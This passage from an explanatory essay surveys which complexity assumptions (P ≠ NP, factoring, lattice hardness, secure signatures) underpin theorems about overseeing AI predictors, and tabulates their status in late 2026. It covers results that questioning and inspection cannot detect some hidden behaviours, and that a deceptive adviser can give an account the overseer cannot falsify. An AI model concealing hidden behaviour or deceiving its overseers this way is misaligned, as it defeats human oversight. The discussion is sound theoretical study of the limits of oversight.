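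The refutation matters more for results that relied on the hypothesis, such as the claim that finding groups of k people who all know one another, among n people, takes time that grows roughly as n^k. Counting these groups is at least as hard as finding them, and Dwork and colleagues assumed that counting them is hard when they proved that a predictor must use a lot of computation if tests can query it on any input. Their assumption has lost support but hasn't been refuted, because, as Computational Complexity points out, a claim can still be true when the hypothesis behind it fails. They also proved a weaker version from a milder assumption, that efficient algorithms, even randomized ones, can't solve every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

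The case for P ≠ NP has always been indirect. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft that gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find an efficient method for an NP-complete problem. The second, which the draft's author found more convincing, is that such a method would solve every problem in NP at once. Years of failed attempts were also a reason to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the first reason now deserves less weight, but the second is unaffected.

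Rumours in November that someone had broken RSA encryption, which relies on factoring being hard, were false, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The actual discovery, by Anthropic, was a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, making it much less efficient than known attacks. It matters because it shows that enlarging the structured parts of these systems would add less security than experts had thought.

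Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the case for relying on them. The lattice assumption that Goldwasser and colleagues used is about unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The weaknesses announced on 5 December could change the position again, because outsiders can't yet tell which assumptions they affect. But the theorem about hidden behaviour requires only that at least one secure signature scheme exists.

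| Result | What it assumes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient method can recognise every inconsistent set of probabilities | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Some conflicts between a theory and the evidence have no short certificate | NP ≠ coNP | Open |
| Some worlds need an expensive predictor if tests can ask it anything | Counting groups of acquaintances is hard | Open, but with less support since October |
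| Efficient charlatans can't always pass the factoring test | Factoring is hard | No efficient method published for ordinary computers |
| Questioning can't find some hidden behaviours | A secure signature scheme exists | Not refuted |
| Inspection can't find them either, for one simple training method | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | No better attack in the November results |
| Some predictor passes any given class of limited tests | Nothing unproved | Proved |

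The lower bound for debate also needs no assumption about hard problems, because it counts human judgements instead of computing steps.

If someone proved that P equals NP and found a practical way to solve NP problems, an overseer could detect any inconsistency in a list of probabilities and find any short certificate that existed. Secure digital signatures would be impossible, so the theorem about hidden behaviour would no longer apply. The authority still couldn't use the method to discover the truth about the spring, because the adviser's account of it contains no inconsistency.
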